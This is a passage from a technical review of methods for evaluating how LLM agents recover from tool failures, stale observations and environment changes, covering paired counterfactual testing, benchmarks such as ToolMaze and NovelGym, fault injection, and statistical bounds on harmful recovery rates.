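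Diagnosis, harm and handoff are harder to score, but earlier studies offer methods. *ReplayRCA* tests a diagnosis by acting on it. The AppWorld study finds harm by comparing copies of the databases. ImpasseBench marks the step at which an agent has enough evidence to hand over.

Whether an agent counts as having recovered depends on how the test defines finishing the task. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) asked agents to read incident files in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, then create an issue, write a report and verify both. Of 1,879 runs with a known outcome, 318 produced the right issue and report but didn't meet all the requirements. In 311 of those, the agent hadn't read everything it was told to read. The prompt already contained the text of the report, so an agent could get the right result without reading the files.

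### How one success rate hides harm

Suppose a shop tests an agent on 100 orders, once with a recovery step and once without it.

| | Succeeds with the step | Fails with the step |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds without the step** | 55 | 15 |
| **Fails without the step** | 19 | 11 |

The step raises the success rate from 70% to 74%, but it rescued 19 orders and ruined 15 that would have gone through. A step that rescued four orders and ruined none would have the same success rate. If a ruined order costs the shop three times what a rescued order is worth, the first step scores 19 − 45 = −26 and the second scores +4.

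When an agent tried to finish with steps outstanding, Gupta gave it either advice about those steps or a neutral message telling it to take one more turn. For GPT-4.1 mini, the average difference in success between the two was zero, because the agent succeeded only with the advice in eight pairs of runs and only with the neutral message in another eight.

GPT-4o mini did worse with the advice. In two pairs it succeeded only with the advice, and in 20 it succeeded only with the neutral message. In all 20, the agent had hit a temporary limit on requests. After reading the advice, it made no more tool calls and reported that the task was incomplete. The advice ended with an instruction to do this if a step remained blocked, which may be why the agent gave up, but Gupta couldn't isolate the cause.

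The two runs in each of these pairs had the same task and fault, but each run started from the beginning, so they could diverge before any message arrived. Across three models, 42 pairs had different outcomes, and in 23 of those only one run ever received a message, so the wording can't explain those differences.

### Running the same state with and without recovery

*Paired counterfactual testing* avoids this problem by copying the agent's situation, including its environment, conversation and history, just before the recovery step. One copy continues with the recovery step and the other without it. A *rescue* is a pair where only the copy with the step succeeds, and a *harm* is a pair where only the copy without it succeeds.

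*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method in ALFWorld, a simulated household, with Qwen3-14B as the agent. A quarter of the way through each task, the researchers left the agent's observation correct, replaced it with an older one, or removed its content, without changing the household itself. After zero, one, two or four more actions, one copy of the agent refreshed its observation by looking around again.

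On 106 tasks, refreshing an observation that was two steps out of date turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. Refreshing an observation that was already correct turned 2 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures. Only tasks whose outcome changed show whether refreshing helped, and a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. On another 100 tasks, refreshing raised success by 4 percentage points when observations were old and made no net difference when they were correct, so the benefit is uncertain.

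The delay had no clear effect. At every delay, on tasks the agent normally completed, refreshing helped 14 to 18 percentage points more when the observation was old than when it was correct. With a correct observation, refreshing could only harm these tasks, because they would have succeeded without it. Testing only on such tasks therefore makes an unneeded refresh look more harmful than it is across all tasks.

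Old observations also reduced task completion more than missing ones. In a separate test without refreshing, the agent completed 81% of tasks with correct observations, 72% with a missing one and 60% with one that was two steps old. This may be because an agent can see that an observation is missing, whereas an old one looks normal.

Xiao and colleagues then compared refreshing with replanning, in which the agent reconsiders its next actions without looking again. They also tried a refresh that hid the new observation from the agent. The table shows the percentage-point change in success rate on 67 tasks.

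| Recovery step | Correct observation, no delay | Observation two steps old, delay of four actions |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh | −9.0 | +13.4 |
| Refresh with the result hidden | −6.0 | +10.4 |
| Replan | −14.9 | +1.5 |

Refreshing did better than replanning in both conditions, but new facts explain only part of the gain. Eight of the ten tasks that a full refresh rescued also succeeded when the agent couldn't see the result. The agent always chose its most probable next words, so it may have been stuck in a loop that any interruption would break. The margin of error printed for replanning with an old observation looks like a misprint, so it's unclear how precise the +1.5 is.

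The same paired runs can teach a harness when to refresh. Xiao and colleagues trained models to predict the chance of success without a refresh, p₀, and with one, p₁. Their program scores a refresh as

(1 − p₀) p₁ − λ p₀ (1 − p₁)

where λ is the weight given to harm, set to 2. If p₀ is 0.3 and p₁ is 0.6, the score is 0.42 − 0.24 = 0.18, which favours refreshing. If p₀ is 0.6 and p₁ is 0.7, the score is 0.28 − 0.36 = −0.08, so the program leaves the agent alone even though refreshing would help slightly on average. It also refreshes only if it predicts at least an 88% chance that the agent has received a wrong observation and at least a 5% chance that the run will fail. In 300 new runs, the program made 11 rescues and two harms, and never interrupted an agent with correct observations. A simpler program that refreshed about as often, whenever something looked wrong, made six rescues and no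 harms. The difference in success rate between the two could be due to chance.

Most agents choose their words partly at random, so running each copy only once can give misleading counts of rescues and harms. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success from some state, with or without the recovery step. A quarter of the pairs will look like rescues and another quarter like harms, even though the step does nothing. A tester should therefore run each copy several times, as *ReplayRCA* does, and compare success rates for each state.

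### Comparing different kinds of help

A recovery step can also seem to help only because it makes the agent do something different. *TraceGraph* (Nian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 real software bugs. Its detector looks for a *trap*, a situation resembling those in past runs that mostly failed. When it found one, the software copied the files and the conversation so that the agent could continue in three ways. One copy had no help, another chose its words more randomly, and the third read a diagnostic note that quoted its last command and error. The note told the agent to reread the evidence, make one small change, and discard any edit the evidence didn't support.

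| Model | Traps | Fixed with no help | Fixed with more random sampling | Fixed with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 214 | 29.4% | 30.8% | 34.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 196 | 48.0% | 52.6% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 206 | 44.7% | 48.1% | 45.6% |
| All three | 616 | 40.4% | 43.5% | 42.9% |

The agents fixed two in five of these bugs without help, so an agent can often get out of a "trap" on its own. Overall, more random sampling helped about as much as the note, although it gave the agent no diagnosis. A test that compared the note only with no help could have made the diagnosis look responsible for a gain that extra variety also produces. The best choice seems to differ by model, but most of the differences for individual models could be due to chance.

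Nian and colleagues report net gains but not the total numbers of rescues and harms. They describe one harm, in which GLM-5.1 was fixing a bug in the Django web framework. It succeeded both without help and with more random sampling. With the note, it focused on a single example, and its fix broke three tests that had previously passed.

### A benchmark of tool failures

These tests compare recovery steps, while a benchmark can compare whole agents. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolMaze, which has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools for jobs such as booking flights or checking stock. It makes particular tools fail in four ways, because each fault is either visible or hidden and either temporary or permanent. A timeout is a visible fault, and a negative stock count is a hidden one. A retry works if the fault is temporary, but if it is permanent the agent needs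 another route or has to stop.

The experiment tested nine models, with and without a warning that tools might fail. The warning told agents to check whether results made sense and to stop if a required step was impossible. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of three models completed.

| Model | No fault | Visible, temporary | Visible, permanent | Hidden, temporary | Hidden, permanent |
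|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| The same, warned | – | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| The same, warned | – | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 22.8 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| The same, warned | – | 44.3 | 25.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |

The warning helped Claude and Gemini a great deal, especially with hidden faults, but made little difference to MiniMax. Kraishan's agents didn't benefit from an instruction to check each result, so the effect of a warning probably depends on the model, the wording and how obviously wrong the result is. Zhu and colleagues describe using the warning only in runs with faults and report no false-alarm rate, so it's unclear whether a warned agent would also reject good results.

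They measure recovery separately from success. An agent recovers if it retries a temporary fault, finds a way round a permanent one, or stops when there is no way round. With the warning, the average recovery rate was 81% for visible temporary faults, 38% for visible permanent ones, 28% for hidden temporary ones and 18% for hidden permanent ones. They also calculate a recovery cost:

cost = 1 − (fewest calls needed) / (calls made)

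An agent that needs four calls and makes ten scores 0.6, because six of the ten calls were wasted. A failed run scores 1, so a high average can come from wasted calls or failed runs.

Success on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to recovery. Among the six open models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in success on tasks without faults, but only 4.9 points in recovery. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) compared the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of one model and found that the larger version kept no larger a share of its normal score when tools failed. Both comparisons cover few models, but they are a reason to test recovery directly.

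### Changing the world after training

Tool benchmarks mostly test whether an agent can complete one task, while novelty benchmarks test whether it can adapt to a lasting change. In *NovelGym*, Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) train an agent until it does its task well, change the rules, let it practise, and test it again. They use a version of the pogo-stick task from RAPid-Learn and compare RAPid-Learn with a plain learner that starts from the policy it learned before the change.

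| Measure | Fence round the trees: RAPid-Learn | Fence: plain learner | Crafting table on fire: RAPid-Learn | Fire: plain learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success before the change | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Immediate drop, in points | 41 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Steps needed to adapt | 66,400 | 702,000 | 252,000 | 127,000 |
| Success after adapting | 95% | 92% | 95% | 96% |
| Extra steps per task afterwards | 169 | 91 | 143 | 103 |

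RAPid-Learn adapted to the fence about ten times faster, but its solution took longer to carry out. The text of the paper claims that the agents with a planner adapted faster to every change, but its own results show the plain learner adapting to the fire in half the time. (The last row follows the paper's label that lower is better, because its formula subtracts the other way round.)

Some novelty tests score detection, though *NovelGym* doesn't. In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), an agent plays Monopoly while evaluators change details such as rents or the positions of properties. The agent gets credit for detecting a change only if it raised no false alarm beforehand, so an agent that raises alarms constantly gets no credit. This single score can't distinguish an agent that misses changes from one that raises alarms too early.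 The evaluators also kept the details of the changes secret from the developers, which makes it harder to tailor an agent to the test. *NovPhy* (2023) measures detection delay as the number of tasks an agent attempts before it reports the change, so the best possible score is 1.

*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) gives an agent 1 point for completing its mission after a change, 0.5 for detecting the change and aborting, and 0 for failing. The right score for aborting depends on the task, since stopping may be worth almost as much as finishing or almost nothing.

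### Injected faults and natural ones

*Fault injection* means causing a known failure on purpose. The tester knows what went wrong and when, can repeat the fault for every agent, and can include rare or dangerous faults. Kaynar and colleagues point out that general benchmarks such as WebArena and SWE-bench don't control the type of fault, how long it lasts, or whether another route exists. When an agent fails a task on one of these benchmarks, it's hard to tell whether it recovered badly or couldn't have done the task even without a fault.

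Fault-injection tests need their own controls. Iannillo and colleagues put software between the agent and its tools, then ran every task both with faults and with the software passing everything through unchanged. The average score fell from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10 with faults, and the unchanged runs showed that the extra software didn't cause the drop. A tester should also confirm that the fault happened. In 55 of 450 runs with injection switched on, no fault occurred, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. Excluding those runs increased the measured drop from 60% to 67%.

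Agents also behave differently from run to run even without a fault. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) therefore includes 8 to 13 clean runs of each task as well as 15 to 25 runs with damaged model weights.

Injected faults are limited to those that testers choose, and they may be easier to notice than natural ones, as they were for the surgical robot's detector. Failures that occur in real use include faults that nobody thought to inject. But their causes are often uncertain, serious ones may be rare, and the records can leave out failures that nobody noticed.

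Iannillo and colleagues tried to make injected faults more realistic by copying the mix of failures reported in 1,774 public software projects. A language model classified 57,240 discussions, and the mix was 91% permanent faults, 8% intermittent and under 1% temporary. The researchers treat this mix as a stress test, because people are more likely to report persistent faults that they can reproduce. Temporary faults are therefore probably underreported.

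The mix of temporary and permanent faults can change how well an agent appears to recover. At ToolMaze's average recovery rates for warned agents, an agent would recover from about 77% of visible faults if 90% of them were temporary, but only 42% if 90% were permanent. A sensible approach is to inject each type of fault, measure how well the agent handles it, and weight the results by how often that type occurs in the agent's own logs. The logs will still undercount hidden faults, so a tester should also check a random sample of runs that seemed successful.

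### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose an agent recovers from 60 injected faults without causing harm. Its true rate of harmful recovery could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of no harm in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.049

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%. If it were higher, a clean result would have less than a 5% chance. The upper bound is roughly 3/n after n clean tests, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean tests (299 exactly), and 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one test ends in harm, showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 470 tests in total.

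Each test has to include a fault. If a fault occurs in one task out of 50, it would take about 15,000 ordinary tasks to see 300 natural faults, which is a strong practical reason to inject faults. A 1% bound on the rate of harmful recoveries may also be too weak for a busy agent, since one that handles 200 faults a day could still make two harmful recoveries a day.

A tester who requires a perfect record can also reject a good agent. If its true rate of harm is 0.2%, well below the 1% limit, the agent still has a 45% chance of causing at least one harm in 300 tests. The tester should therefore decide before testing how many harms to allow and how many tests that requires.

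Repeating one task 60 times doesn't give 60 independent tests, because the same weakness can affect every run. Similar tasks may not be independent either. In Gupta's result for GPT-4o mini, treating the nine tasks as independent gives a p-value of about 0.016 for the harm from advice, which would normally count as significant. But the tasks came from three families of similar incidents, and treating each family as one unit raises the p-value to 0.25.

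Crashed runs aren't clean tests either. Of the 216 planned pairs for GPT-4.1, 28 had no usable outcome. Depending on how those would have ended, the advice could have changed the success rate by anywhere from −4.6 to +11.1 percentage points.

The bound applies only to the agent as tested, on similar tasks and faults. If the agent stores new lessons or its developer retrains it, its behaviour may change, and the 300 clean tests no longer support the bound. A tester can freeze the agent's memory after approval, or keep a set of faults the agent hasn't seen and retest with them after each update.
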